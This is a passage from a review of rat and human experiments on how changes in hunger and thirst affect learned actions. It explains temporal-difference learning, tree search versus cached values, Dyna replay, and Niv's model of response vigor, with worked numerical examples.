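Balleine and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that a rat about to reach the sugar may have its most striking features in mind, such as its sweetness, but have only a vaguer idea of it when performing an earlier action. Illness might spoil the striking features at once, but the vaguer ones only when the rat tastes the sugar again. The second is that the sight of a lever or chain that has come to signal food may give the later action a Pavlovian boost, which illness or a change in need can remove directly. The earlier action lacks this boost, so it depends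 on what the rat has learned about the food's value by tasting it.

Independent evidence supports the Pavlovian explanation. Corbit and Balleine found that a separate signal for food increased the later action but not the earlier one. Corbit, Muir and Balleine also damaged two parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. Damage to its shell stopped Pavlovian signals from affecting rats' actions but left the rats able to adjust to a devalued outcome. Damage to its core did the opposite. If the Pavlovian explanation is right, a rat that adjusts an action to a new need before tasting the outcome in that state has not necessarily worked out the action's consequences.

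### After long training

These results apply to rats with a moderate amount of training. In 1995, Dickinson, Balleine and three colleagues tested whether the findings hold after much more training. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, gave some of them pellets while they were sated, and tested them in extinction. After moderate training, sated rats pressed less if they had previously eaten the pellets while sated, as before. After extended training, sated rats pressed somewhat less than hungry ones whether or not they had eaten the pellets while sated, as Niv and colleagues describe.

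Two further experiments in the same study complicate the reading of this result as a habit, in which the lever press no longer depends on what a pellet is worth. Extended training gives a rat more practice at pressing and also more pellets while it is hungry, and the second experiment traced the effect to the pellets. In the third, the rats had more of the pellets while sated, and they then pressed less in the test, even after extended training. So their pressing still depended on the pellet's worth. Perhaps a rat that has eaten hundreds of pellets while hungry is so sure of their worth that a few disappointing ones are not enough to change its estimate.

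Experiments that used illness to devalue the outcome also provide evidence for habits. Niv and colleagues cite several in which rats kept pressing after extended training, even though they had tasted the devalued outcome again. Niv and colleagues wanted to know how a change of need affects such a habit if the outcome's value no longer matters. A switch from hunger to satiety cannot answer this, because there are three reasons to expect less pressing: the pellet is worth less, general drive is lower, and the rat's internal state no longer matches the one it trained in.

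They therefore trained thirteen hungry rats for fifteen sessions to press a lever for sugar solution, which is valuable to both hungry and thirsty rats. They then tested six rats hungry and seven thirsty. The thirsty rats pressed less in extinction, although they drank just as much solution when it was freely available afterwards. In another experiment, rats trained while sated did not press more when thirsty, whether they had worked for solution or pellets, although they did drink more solution. Niv and colleagues conclude that need affects a well-practised action through general drive and generalisation decrement rather than through the value of its outcome.

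The drop in pressing in the thirsty rats does suggest a generalisation decrement. But the rats had no chance to drink the solution while thirsty before the test. Without that experience, Dickinson and Dawson's rats also ignored what their lever had delivered, and they had far too little training for habit to explain this. Showing that extended training had made the difference would have required a group that had already tasted the solution while thirsty and still took no account of it.

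## Caching and tree search as two ways to compute value, 1988 to 2006

A hungry rat that has to press a lever and then push open a flap for food gets no reward for the press itself. The first turn in a maze and an early move in chess also bring no immediate reward. The update rule for the two levers cannot handle such actions, because it moves a cached value towards the reward that has just arrived, which is zero after the first action. From the late 1980s, computer scientists worked out precise methods for valuing actions whose reward comes later, and theorists of the brain then used these methods to reinterpret the experiments on hunger and thirst.

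### Predictions that learn from later predictions

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the first formal treatment of one such method, *temporal-difference learning*, which moves each prediction towards the next one instead of waiting for the final result. Sutton's example is a forecaster who estimates each day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. If the estimate rises from 50 per cent on Monday to 75 per cent on Tuesday, a conventional method still waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers the week's forecasts depending on whether it rains. A temporal-difference method uses Tuesday's estimate immediately to raise the forecast it makes on days like Monday.

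Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned this way in 1959, by comparing its evaluations of successive positions, but nobody had explained why the method worked. Sutton proved for some special cases that the predictions settle on the right values. The method also needs less memory, because the learner need not store the whole week's forecasts until Saturday.

For an agent that moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r on the way, the simplest version of the rule is

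V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the cached value of the situation, the total reward the agent expects from there on. Many versions shrink V(s′) a little so that distant rewards count for less. The prediction error in brackets can now be positive even when no reward arrives. If a rat turns into a corridor that usually leads to food, it expects more reward than it did before, and the turn gets the credit. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins developed in 1989, applies the same idea to actions. It replaces V(s′) with the highest cached value among the actions available in s′.

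Temporal-difference learning interested neuroscientists because its prediction error resembles the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. According to Daw and colleagues' chapter on the basal ganglia, these neurons fire in a burst after an unexpected reward or a cue that signals one, but not after a reward the animal expects. If the response to a cue comes from a cached value, it should stay the same when the animal's need changes after training, while the response to the food should change at once. Nobody had directly tested either prediction when Daw and colleagues wrote in 2005.

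### Searching a tree of possible futures

A model-based agent can value a chain of actions by *tree search*. It uses its forward model to list the situations that each action could lead to, then the situations that could follow from those, until it reaches outcomes. Then it works backwards, giving each situation the value of the best action available there. Daw and colleagues write this as

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

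The sum is over the situations that action a might lead to, and the maximum is over the actions available in each. The value of a situation that ends the task is the utility of its outcome.

Suppose that turning left at the start of a maze leads to a junction with a pellet in one arm, and turning right leads to a junction with sugar solution in one arm. The other arm of each junction is empty. With the utilities from the two-lever example, a hungry agent that searches the tree values the left junction at 1.0 and the right one at 0.6, so it turns left. When it is thirsty, the same search gives 0 and 1.0, so it turns right.

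This maze has only four paths. A maze with ten two-way choices in a row has 1,024, and one with twenty has more than a million. An agent can save effort by *pruning*, which means exploring only some of the paths, but it may then overlook a prize or a danger. It can also search a few steps ahead and use cached values for everything beyond that. It then adjusts to a new need only for outcomes within reach of its search, because it learned the cached values under the old need.

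### What it costs to relearn

Caching avoids the search, but cached values take time to correct. Suppose the two-lever agent trained while hungry and is now thirsty, with a learning rate of α = 0.1. A pellet is now worth 0, so each press of the left lever multiplies its cached value by 0.9. The value falls from 0.99 to 0.89, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65 and then 0.58, which is below the right lever's 0.59, so the agent switches after five unrewarding presses.

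Relearning takes much longer when the pellet lies at the end of a chain of actions. Suppose the agent has to pull a chain, press a lever and push open a flap, and that each action has a cached value of 1.0 when the pellet's utility drops to 0. On each pass the agent performs all three actions. If F, L and C are the values for the flap, the lever and the chain, one-step updates give

F ← 0.9F

L ← 0.9L + 0.1F

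C ← 0.9C + 0.1L

where the values on the right are those from before the pass. The first pass lowers F to 0.9 and leaves the other two at 1.0, because pressing the lever still led to a flap worth 1.0. The second pass lowers L to 0.99. C does not move until the third pass, when it falls to 0.999.

| Passes through the chain | Flap (one step from the pellet) | Lever (two steps) | Chain (three steps) |
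|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 27 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

After n passes, F is 0.9ⁿ, and it first drops below one half at n = 7. The formula for C is

C = 0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ + [n(n − 1)/2] × 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ⁻²

This is 0.51 at n = 26 and 0.06 + 0.17 + 0.25 = 0.48 at n = 27. So half the correction reaches the flap after 7 passes, the lever after 17 and the chain after 27.

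One-step updating is the slowest of a family of methods in Sutton's 1988 paper. In these methods, a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much of each prediction error the agent also applies to earlier steps. At λ = 0 only the latest step changes, as in the table. At λ = 1 every step in the sequence changes equally, and all three actions would be half corrected after 7 passes, but on each pass the agent would still have to complete the whole sequence and collect a pellet it does not want.

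An agent with a forward model has to change only one number, the pellet's utility under thirst, and its next search then gives all three actions a value of 0. Daw and colleagues write in their chapter that search requires experience only with whatever has changed, while a cache usually requires several experiences of the whole path from decision to outcome. In their simulations, both kinds of learner could learn from eating a devalued food that having it was worth less, but only the search system applied this to the lever press.

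### Retraining a cache with imagined experience

An agent with both a forward model and a cache can update its cache without repeating the actions for real. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described a family of such agents called *Dyna*. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its cached values and its model. It then picks a situation and an action, uses the model to predict what would follow, and applies the same update rule as if this had really happened.

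Sutton tried this in a maze on a six-by-nine grid with a reward only at the goal. Without imagined steps, the agent learned only the last step of the route on its first trip, and each later trip added one more. With a hundred imagined steps for every real one, it generally found the best route by its fourth trip.

Replay could retrain a cache in the same way after a change of need. Once the thirsty agent has tasted a pellet, 27 imagined passes through the three actions lower their values as much as 27 real ones would. But Sutton's model produced only the next situation and a reward, and kept no record of the pellet. If an agent with this model became thirsty, it would keep replaying the reward it had received when hungry, and its cached values would not change.

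Replay also cannot supply information that the model lacks. In one of Sutton's tests, a shortcut opened after the agents had learned a longer route. Only the agent that received a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. The other agents' models did not include the shortcut, so imagined experience could not lead them to it. Similarly, a rat that has never tasted a pellet while thirsty may be unable to learn what pellets are worth in that state by imagining them.

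Dyna makes the animal experiments harder to interpret. If a rat tastes an outcome in its new state one day and faces the levers the next, it may have retrained its cached values in between. It could then adjust on its first press by looking up a cached value, without any search. It would still have needed to know what the lever produces, but it would have used that knowledge before the test.

### Dayan's model of motivation

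Any theory also had to explain why a rat that is no longer hungry pushes the flap less at once but cuts back on lever pressing only after tasting the food while sated. In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001), Dayan proposed that rats value things in two ways. A hard-wired evaluator judges food by the animal's present need and requires no learning. A cue that comes just before food begins to stand in for it, so the evaluator judges the cue as it would the food. An ordinary learned value makes up the rest of the prediction. The shorter the delay between cue and food, the larger the hard-wired share, and the more a change of need affects behaviour straight away. The rat pushes the flap less at once because the flap is the last thing before the food.

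For actions further from the food, Dayan used the *advantage* of an action, which is the amount by which its value exceeds the average value of the situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Part of this advantage comes from a *successor representation*, a stored prediction of which situations will follow an action. The agent combines these predictions with the current worth of those situations to get a value that changes once the animal has tasted the food in its new state. With training, the agent comes to pick the best action every time, so the average rises to that action's value and the action's advantage shrinks to zero. In Dayan's simulation, tasting made a difference from roughly the 25th to the 75th round of training. After that, the value of the situation, including its hard-wired part, controls whether the agent acts. A well-practised action should therefore respond to a change of need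 immediately, without tasting.

This fits Dickinson and colleagues' 1995 finding that extensively trained rats pressed somewhat less when sated, with or without such tasting. But a fall in general drive would produce the same result, and Dayan acknowledged that it was unclear whether fully formed habits can be influenced this way.

The successor representation also shows that there are more than two ways to compute a value. An agent that uses it stores long-run predictions, as a cache does, but it predicts outcomes rather than their worth. The agent can adjust to a new need as quickly as tree search can, but it fails when someone rearranges the walls of a maze, because its stored predictions become wrong. Daw and colleagues conclude in their chapter that experiments with a lever and a food magazine are much too simple to show whether goal-directed actions depend on a full search.

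### Trusting the less uncertain estimate

In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a different explanation, in which tree search and caching run side by side and compete. Evidence from brain damage suggested that rats have both. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation even after very long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, become insensitive even after moderate training. Each method can apparently take over when the other is impaired, so an undamaged brain needs some way to choose between them when they disagree.

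Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. By uncertainty they mean ignorance of the true value, not randomness in the outcomes. An agent cannot predict the next result from a lever that gives a reward half the time, but after thousands of presses it knows the lever's value well. They measure uncertainty as a variance, the expected squared error of an estimate.

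In their model, each system estimates the value of every available action and the variance of that estimate. For each action, the agent uses the estimate with the lower variance. It then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen. Because it compares variances separately for each action, it can use search to value the flap and a cached value for the lever.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison. In this example, each step of search adds 0.004 to the variance, and the cached values of the two actions are equally uncertain.

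| | Search: flap (one step) | Search: lever (two steps) | Cached value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| After moderate training | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| After moderate training, in a new need | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| After long training | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Early in training, search estimates the values of both actions with less variance than caching because it makes better use of scarce data. Once an agent has learned that the flap leads to food, its next search uses this to value every action that leads to the flap. A cache needs repeated experience to pass the same information back to earlier actions, as in the three-action chain.

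More training makes cached values more accurate, but it doesn't remove the error that search itself introduces. Daw and colleagues assume that each step of search adds some error, because a real brain cannot follow every path exactly, while looking up a cached value adds none. They also assume that the world may change, which makes old evidence gradually less relevant and keeps both variances above zero however long training lasts. After long training, the cache has the lower variance for the lever, which needs an extra step of search, but not for the flap.

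Simulations by Daw and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in the animal data. With one lever and one outcome, pressing became insensitive to devaluation after long training, while entering the food magazine stayed sensitive. When two actions produced two different outcomes, pressing stayed sensitive because the agent's experience was spread over more actions and data remained scarce. Rats trained this way also stay sensitive. The evidence about the magazine is weaker, because in the experiment Daw and colleagues used, the effect was statistically significant only when they combined the normal rats with two groups that had brain damage.

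The cache takes over only because the theory assumes some error in search. Without that error, search would be at least as accurate as caching at every stage. One extra step also has a surprisingly large effect in a task with only two steps. In their chapter, Daw and colleagues offer an alternative in which search takes time or energy and the brain gives it up when the likely gain is too small. They also admit that their theory does not yet explain why sensitivity to devaluation depends on whether a lever delivers a reward after a number of presses or after an interval of time.

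### Does tasting teach a value or confirm it?

The same theory offers a new account of incentive learning. Dickinson and Balleine hold the standard view that tasting pellets while sated corrects a rat's out-of-date estimate of their worth. Daw and colleagues argue instead that the search system lowers its estimate as soon as the rat is sated, but that the new estimate is more uncertain because the rat has never had the pellet in this state. The cache's stored values and their uncertainty don't change. In the third row of the table, this shifts control of the lever to the cache, while search keeps control of the flap. Tasting the pellet makes the search system more certain again, and it regains control of the lever.

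This would explain why the last action before the food adjusts at once and the earlier one does not. It also applies to the experiment in which rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, with no flap. The standard view attributes the immediate change to a Pavlovian influence, and Daw and colleagues consider it an advantage that their account does not need this third system. But Corbit and Balleine found that a separate signal for food increased only the action nearer the food. That finding is direct evidence for a Pavlovian influence, and a theory with only two systems does not predict it.

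Experiments with two actions and two outcomes give mixed results. Daw and colleagues expect search to strongly control behaviour in such tasks, so rats should need to taste the outcomes less, or not at all, before adjusting. Rescorla's rats adjusted after illness without tasting the food again, but Dickinson and Dawson's rats first needed to taste the outcomes while thirsty. The theory could explain the second result if the change of need added a great deal of uncertainty, but it doesn't specify that amount in advance, so it could fit either result.

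The evidence from long training is also mixed. Daw and colleagues can easily explain why, in the 1995 study, extra tasting while sated reduced pressing even after extended training. More tasting should make the search system more certain, allowing it to override a well-trained cache. They have more trouble explaining why the effect of extended training came from the pellets the rats had eaten while hungry rather than from practice at pressing, because a cached value for pressing should become more certain through rewarded presses.

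Their account also assumes that an animal knows roughly what an outcome is worth in the new state and only lacks confidence in that value. This is plausible for a sated rat, which has often been full and may expect any food to be worth less in that state. It is much less plausible for Hendersen and Graham's rats, which kept avoiding a heat lamp in the cold until they had felt its warmth there, or for young rats that do not look for food the first time they are hungry. These animals seem to learn the value itself. Sodium raises the opposite problem, because a first shortage is an entirely new need and should favour the cache, yet Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats pressed more straight away. To fit the account, an inborn value for sodium would have to come with a good deal of certainty.

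Disabling the caching system could distinguish the two accounts. If a rat ignores its new need because cached values control its behavior, it should then adjust immediately, without tasting the pellet, which Daw and colleagues call a strong prediction of their theory. On the standard view, disabling the system should make no difference, because the rat would still not know what the pellet is worth. Without such a test, the standard view better explains why animals need to taste an outcome. The uncertainty account adds a reason why the amount of training and the distance from the food should matter.

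### How the task shifts the balance

Daw and colleagues also predicted that unexpected changes in what actions lead to would favour search, and that demanding tasks that leave less capacity for planning would favour caching. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested a related idea with 140 first-year psychology students in Ghent. The usefulness of knowing where an action leads varied during the study, while participants' needs stayed the same.

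On each trial of an online game, a participant saw one of two pairs of spaceships and chose a ship. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. An alien on each planet gave the participant between 0 and 9 points, and the payoffs changed slowly. If a ship from the first pair reaches the red planet and earns 9 points, a model-free learner raises the value of that ship only. A model-based learner also knows which ship in the second pair goes to the red planet, and will choose it if that pair comes up next.

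For the first 125 trials, one group saw the same pair as on the previous trial 80 per cent of the time, while for the other group the pair changed 80 per cent of the time. Frequent changes make the model more useful. In simulations, agents that relied more on the model earned somewhat more points when the pairs usually changed, but not when they usually repeated. Both groups then played another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time. Held and colleagues fitted their choices in this phase with a mixture of the two methods:

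Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The average weight w was 0.79 in the group that was used to changes and 0.67 in the group that was used to repetition, a small to moderate difference. Both groups relied more on the model than on cached values. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how often people returned to a planet after a good or bad result, so the evidence for a shift depends on the fitted mixture. It is also uncertain whether choices that look model-free come from caching, since people with a mistaken model of the game can make the same choices.

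Held and colleagues attribute the shift to people learning whether planning is worth the effort in a particular environment. Uncertainty could have a similar effect, because when the pairs keep changing, a ship's cached value is more often out of date by the time the ship appears again. But the groups differed after the rate of change had become the same for both. Either people had learned a general way of approaching the game, or they were slow to revise how much they trusted each method.

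## Why cached values carry over to needs they do not fit, 2006 to 2021

A cached value does not record which outcome produced it, so the agent has no outcome to revalue when its need changes. Dayan and Berridge describe model-free values as "free-floating" because they can become detached from any specific outcome. The agent keeps using the value under needs other than the one it was learned under, where it may be wrong. This carry-over is called *promiscuous generalisation*, and its form depends on whether the agent's need is among the inputs it learns from.

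### Averaging over needs

Suppose the agent with two levers has no information about its own need. It presses each lever many times, hungry on 80 per cent of presses and thirsty on the rest, in random order. A pellet is worth 1.0 to it when hungry and 0 when thirsty, so the left lever's cached value settles around

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80

Sugar solution is worth 0.6 and 1.0, so the right lever's value settles around

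0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.68

The agent therefore presses for pellets even when it is thirsty. It has pressed the left lever many times when thirsty without getting anything it needed, but it averages those results with the ones from pressing when hungry. More training of the same kind only makes that average more accurate.

Always pressing left is the best the agent can do with the values it stores. This earns 0.80 per press on average, compared with 0.68 for always pressing right. An agent that took its need into account would earn 1.0. If h is the share of presses made when hungry, the two cached values are equal when h = 0.6h + (1 − h), or h = 0.71. Above that share, the agent always presses for pellets. An agent that was hungry half the time would have cached values of 0.50 for left and 0.80 for right, and would make the opposite mistake of pressing for sugar solution when hungry.

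The averages hold only if hunger and thirst alternate often or the agent learns slowly. At a learning rate of 0.2, the last few presses determine most of a cached value. If each need lasts a long time, the value comes to reflect the current need, and the agent makes its mistakes just after each switch.

### When need is one of the inputs

An agent can avoid this averaging by treating its need as part of the situation and storing one number for "left lever, hungry" and another for "left lever, thirsty". It has to learn each number from rewards it receives while it has that need. If it has only been hungry, it has learned no numbers for thirst and can only choose at random when thirsty.

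Few learners keep their needs so strictly apart. A rat is never exactly as hungry as it was the day before, so it would have to start again every day if it did not apply what it had learned at one level of hunger to similar levels. Computer programs do this with a *function approximator*, a formula with adjustable weights that turns any combination of inputs into a value. A very simple one, with its own weights for each lever, is

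Q = b + w₁ × hunger + w₂ × thirst

Hunger and thirst are each either 0 or 1, while b is added whatever the need. All the weights start at zero. After each press, the agent corrects b and the weight for its current need by equal amounts. If it trains only when hungry, the left lever ends up with b = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.5, which add up to the correct value of 1.0. The right lever ends up with 0.3 for each, which adds up to 0.6. The weight for thirst stays at zero because the agent never trained while thirsty.

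When the agent becomes thirsty, w₁ no longer contributes to the lever values, which fall to 0.5 and 0.3. This drop is a generalisation decrement of the kind Hull expected when an internal cue disappears. But the left lever still has the higher value, so an agent that chooses the higher-valued lever still presses for pellets.

| Agent | Left lever when thirsty | Right lever when thirsty | First thirsty press |
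|---|---|---|---|
| No input for need, hungry on 80% of training presses | 0.80 | 0.68 | Left |
| Separate numbers for each need, trained only when hungry | Blank | Blank | Random |
| Weighted sum, trained only when hungry | 0.50 | 0.30 | Left |
| Forward model and known utilities for thirst | 0 | 1.0 | Right |

Training the weighted sum under both needs solves the problem for hunger and thirst, but not for a third need. The weights can then reproduce all four utilities exactly, with b at 0.33 for the left lever and 0.53 for the right. If the agent later becomes short of sodium, and is neither hungry nor thirsty, the lever values depend only on b. The agent then presses the right lever, which delivers sugar solution without salt, because that lever had the higher utility across the two needs used in training. A large neural network might extrapolate differently, but it would have no more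 information about salt.

An agent that generalises at all tends to favour the action that has worked best in the past, whether or not it receives its current need as an input. Practice strengthens this tendency, because an agent that usually takes its highest-valued action gets few chances to discover that another action suits its new need better.

Places and signals can also have cached values, which may draw an animal towards something it does not need. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, modelled a conflict between learned actions and an inborn tendency to approach whatever predicts reward. Pigeons that have learned that a lit key predicts food will peck at the key even when each peck cancels the food. In the model, the strength of the tendency to peck is the cached value of the situation multiplied by a weight, ω. The simulated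 pigeon learned to hold back on nearly every trial when ω was 0.2, but held back on only about 40 per cent of trials when ω was 0.8.

Dayan and colleagues suggest that a cream bun in a bakery could distract someone on the way to work in a similar way. If the bakery's value comes from mornings when the person was hungry, it might still distract them after a large breakfast. This depends on the value staying the same when the need changes, and Dayan and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether Pavlovian values respond to a change of need without any learning.

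### Directing an action and energising it

In *A normative perspective on motivation*, Niv and colleagues examined how needs affect habits, assuming that animals try to maximise utility. A need can *direct* behaviour towards the action with the most valuable outcome, and it can *energise* behaviour so that the animal acts faster. They argued that a need can direct habits properly only if the animal experienced that need during training. A new need can still energise habits, but they may be the wrong habits for that need.

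Niv (2007), in *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic*, gives the example of a hungry rat trained for a long time to press one lever for food and another for water. If the rat becomes thirsty, it should keep pressing mainly the food lever until it relearns the value of each lever. This prediction is hard to test because rats that learn two actions with two different outcomes tend not to form habits.

The energising effect closely resembles Hull's general drive. Hull treated this effect as a basic property of needs, but Niv and colleagues tried to explain why hurrying would be worthwhile, even in actions that do not satisfy the need.

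### Why a hungry animal should hurry

Niv, Daw and Dayan, in *How fast to work*, simulated a rat that chooses both what to do and how long to take over it. The time it takes is the *latency*, τ. Acting quickly costs effort, which they set at K/τ, so that halving the time doubles this cost. Acting slowly delays all the rewards that come afterwards. If the rat earns r̄ per second on average, after subtracting the cost of its effort, then taking τ seconds over an action costs it r̄τ in lost earnings. The total cost is

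C(τ) = K/τ + r̄τ

This is lowest where its slope is zero:

−K/τ² + r̄ = 0, so τ = √(K/r̄)

If the average reward rate quadruples, the best latency halves. The formula contains r̄, which is the same for every action, and K, which measures how tiring it is to hurry a particular action. It does not include what the action produces, so an animal can use it to set the speed of a habit even though a cached value does not record the outcome.

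Suppose a rat does almost nothing but press a lever, K is 1 and eating takes no time. If each press brings an average utility of u, the rat's net reward rate is u/τ − 1/τ², which reaches its maximum of u²/4 when τ = 2/u. Suppose the rat also grooms itself occasionally, and that hurrying is more tiring when it grooms, so K is 4 for grooming.

| | Less hungry | Hungrier |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility per press | 1 | 2 |
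| Net reward per second | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Best time for a press | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Best time for a bout of grooming | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |

The hungrier rat should groom twice as fast because it can then get back to the lever sooner, even though grooming itself brings no food. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, use this reasoning to explain why hungry rats seem jumpy and do everything faster. The increase in speed depends on how much more a pellet is worth to a hungrier rat. Niv and colleagues found no data that settled this, so they chose the figures for their simulations arbitrarily.

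The square-root formula applies when every press is equally likely to be rewarded. Some levers instead reward only the first press after a wait of unpredictable length. A slower press on such a lever is more likely to be rewarded, because the wait is more likely to be over. The best latency is therefore longer and has no simple formula, though hunger still generally shortens it.

In a simulation with a lever of this kind, raising the utility of food by 50 per cent directed the rat to choose the lever more often, at the expense of activities such as grooming. It also energised the rat, which performed those other activities faster. Another simulation addressed the stranger observation that hungry animals sometimes work harder for water. Niv and colleagues assumed that a hungry rat in a chamber with only water could expect food elsewhere, such as in its home cage. When they raised r̄ by 4 per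 cent and left the value of water unchanged, the rat did everything somewhat faster.

This is difficult to apply to a need that has only just changed, because if a rat learns r̄ from the rewards it receives, its estimate will be as out of date as its cached values. Niv assumes that the animal can at least tell whether its reward rate is likely to rise or fall, from the strength of the new need and whether it has reason to expect something that will satisfy it. That is plausible, but it requires some knowledge of outcomes, which a purely model-free agent does not have. A wrong estimate can also make a mistake worse, because a thirsty rat that expects plenty of reward and habitually presses for pellets will press for them faster.

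Niv and colleagues also proposed that the brain's background level of dopamine represents r̄. This would explain why drugs that increase dopamine can make animals more active before they have had time to learn anything. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), an experiment in which healthy people decided how much effort to make, reports that dopamine acted separately from the cost of lost time. This is evidence against dopamine being the signal for r̄, though r̄ could still control speed in some other way.

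### Testing well-trained rats in a new need

Niv and colleagues ran two experiments with extensively trained rats to find out which effects of need remain once pressing has become a habit. They compared what should happen if pressing depended on the outcome's worth, on general drive, or on how well the rat's state in the test matched its state in training.

| Change of need | If worth matters | If general drive matters | If the match matters | Pressing in the test |
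|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger to thirst, for sugar solution | No change | Unclear | Less | Less |
| Satiety to thirst, for sugar solution | More | More | Less | No reliable change |
| Satiety to thirst, for sugar pellets | No change | More | Less | No reliable change |

All the rats had fifteen sessions with a single lever. In most of these sessions, the first press after an average wait of 30 seconds delivered sugar, a schedule that tends to produce habits. Adding a second lever with a different outcome would have made habits less likely, so to weaken the association between the chamber and the sugar, Niv and colleagues put the rats in the chamber for three 20-minute sessions with no lever and no sugar.

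In the hunger-to-thirst experiment, the rats then had a day of free food and water so that the group about to be made thirsty would not still be hungry. The next day the experimenters took away food from one group and water from the other. In extinction, the seven thirsty rats pressed less often than the six hungry rats. This difference was not left over from training, because the groups had finished training at similar rates, about 18 and 20 presses a minute. The thirsty rats also drank slightly less sugar solution afterwards, but that difference could have been due to chance, and the difference in pressing remained after statistical adjustment for it.

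A generalisation decrement explains this result best, though thirst may also have produced less drive than hunger. The solution's lower value is a less likely explanation because the thirsty rats drank it readily. However, a rat may drink a lot of something it would not work hard for.

The satiety-to-thirst experiment used nineteen rats in four groups of four or five. They trained with free access to food and water, and about half then went without water for a day. The thirsty rats drank more solution than the sated ones but ate no more pellets. Yet the thirsty rats that had worked for solution pressed, if anything, slightly less than the sated rats that had done so. They visited the food magazine somewhat more often, which would fit the earlier finding that the action nearest the food responds directly to need, but both differences could be due to chance.

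Niv and colleagues suggest that thirst had two opposite effects on pressing. It raised general drive, but it also made the rats' internal state different from the one in training. If drive multiplied pressing by 1.25 and the mismatch multiplied it by 0.8, pressing would not change. But any two factors whose product is 1 would fit equally well, and so would no effect of either kind. This is weak support for the claim that needs energise habits, especially as thirst had made the solution more valuable and so should have raised the average reward rate.

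Training some rats sated and others thirsty, then testing half of each group in each state, would help separate the effect of thirst from the effect of changing state. Suppose thirst multiplies pressing by d and a change in either direction multiplies it by m. Compared with rats that had the same training but did not change state, rats switched from sated to thirsty would press d × m times as much, and rats switched from thirsty to sated would press m/d times as much. Multiplying these two ratios gives m². If the ratios were 1.0 and 0.64, for example, m would be 0.8 and d would be 1.25.

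The small groups are also a problem. An experiment comparing two groups of five has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about two standard deviations. A moderate rise in pressing for the solution could easily have gone unnoticed.

The rats had also never drunk the solution while thirsty before the test. Niv and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no effect of such experience on extensively trained behaviour. In the 1995 study by Dickinson and colleagues, for example, extensively trained rats pressed somewhat less when sated, whether or not they had already eaten the pellets in that state. However, a follow-up experiment that gave rats more pellets while they were sated did find an effect. A better argument from Niv and colleagues is that moderately trained rats without this experience show neither a generalisation decrement nor an effect of drive. If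 that is right, inexperience alone cannot explain why their own thirsty rats pressed less for the solution after being trained hungry. It could still explain why thirst did not make the rats trained while sated press more for it.

Niv and colleagues relied on the training schedule to produce habits and did not devalue the sugar to check that it had. They also used only one lever, so they could not test the main prediction of promiscuous generalisation, that an animal whose need has changed will choose the action that suited its old need. The experiments are better evidence that a change of internal state weakens a well-practised action than that the animal ignores the outcome.

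### Hungry people playing for money

van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2021), in *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, tested whether hunger changes how much people rely on each method when the reward is not food. Thirty-two healthy adults played a game twice, about a week apart. They came once after 14 hours without food and once after a full breakfast, and the order varied between people.

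In each of 201 rounds, a player chose one of two rockets. Each rocket flew to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet the rest of the time. The player then chose between two aliens on that planet, each of which might give a point worth one penny. The chance of a point drifted between 25 and 75 per cent, so players had to keep learning.

The unusual flights separate the two methods. If a rocket goes to the wrong planet and the player wins a point there, a model-free player tends to choose the same rocket again, because that choice paid. A model-based player switches to the other rocket, which is more likely to go to the planet with the generous alien. van Swieten and colleagues measured how often players chose the same rocket again after each kind of round, and combined these proportions into two scores:

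Model-free = (usual, win) + (unusual, win) − (usual, loss) − (unusual, loss)

Model-based = (usual, win) + (unusual, loss) − (usual, loss) − (unusual, win)

Fasting had a small to moderate effect on the model-free score, raising it by about 0.1 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). The model-based score hardly changed, although its interval, from −0.08 to 0.10, does not rule out a small effect in either direction. Van Swieten and colleagues also fitted a mixture of the two methods to the choices. In this analysis, hunger made players' cached values for the rockets change faster after each result, but did not reliably change how much weight those values had. Hunger therefore seems to have sped up model-free learning without necessarily making people rely more on the values it produced.

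Hungry players also earned about seven more points per session, but this is poor evidence that they chose better, because in this version of the game players should in theory earn about the same whether they plan, rely on cached values or choose at random.

The reward was money, so the effect was not specific to food. Energising is not specific to food either, but this effect appeared in learning rather than speed. Hungry players took 616 milliseconds on average to choose a rocket, compared with 640 when they had eaten, and the difference could be due to chance. The game is not a strong test of energising, because the number of rounds was fixed and players could not earn more by playing faster.

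Some of the apparent model-free learning may have come from misunderstanding the task, because someone who misunderstands how the rockets work can plan carefully and still appear model-free. van Swieten and colleagues acknowledge that hungry people may have paid less attention to the instructions. They argue that any bias in the scores should affect both sessions equally, since each person played both when hungry and when full, but this would not hold if hunger itself caused the misunderstanding.

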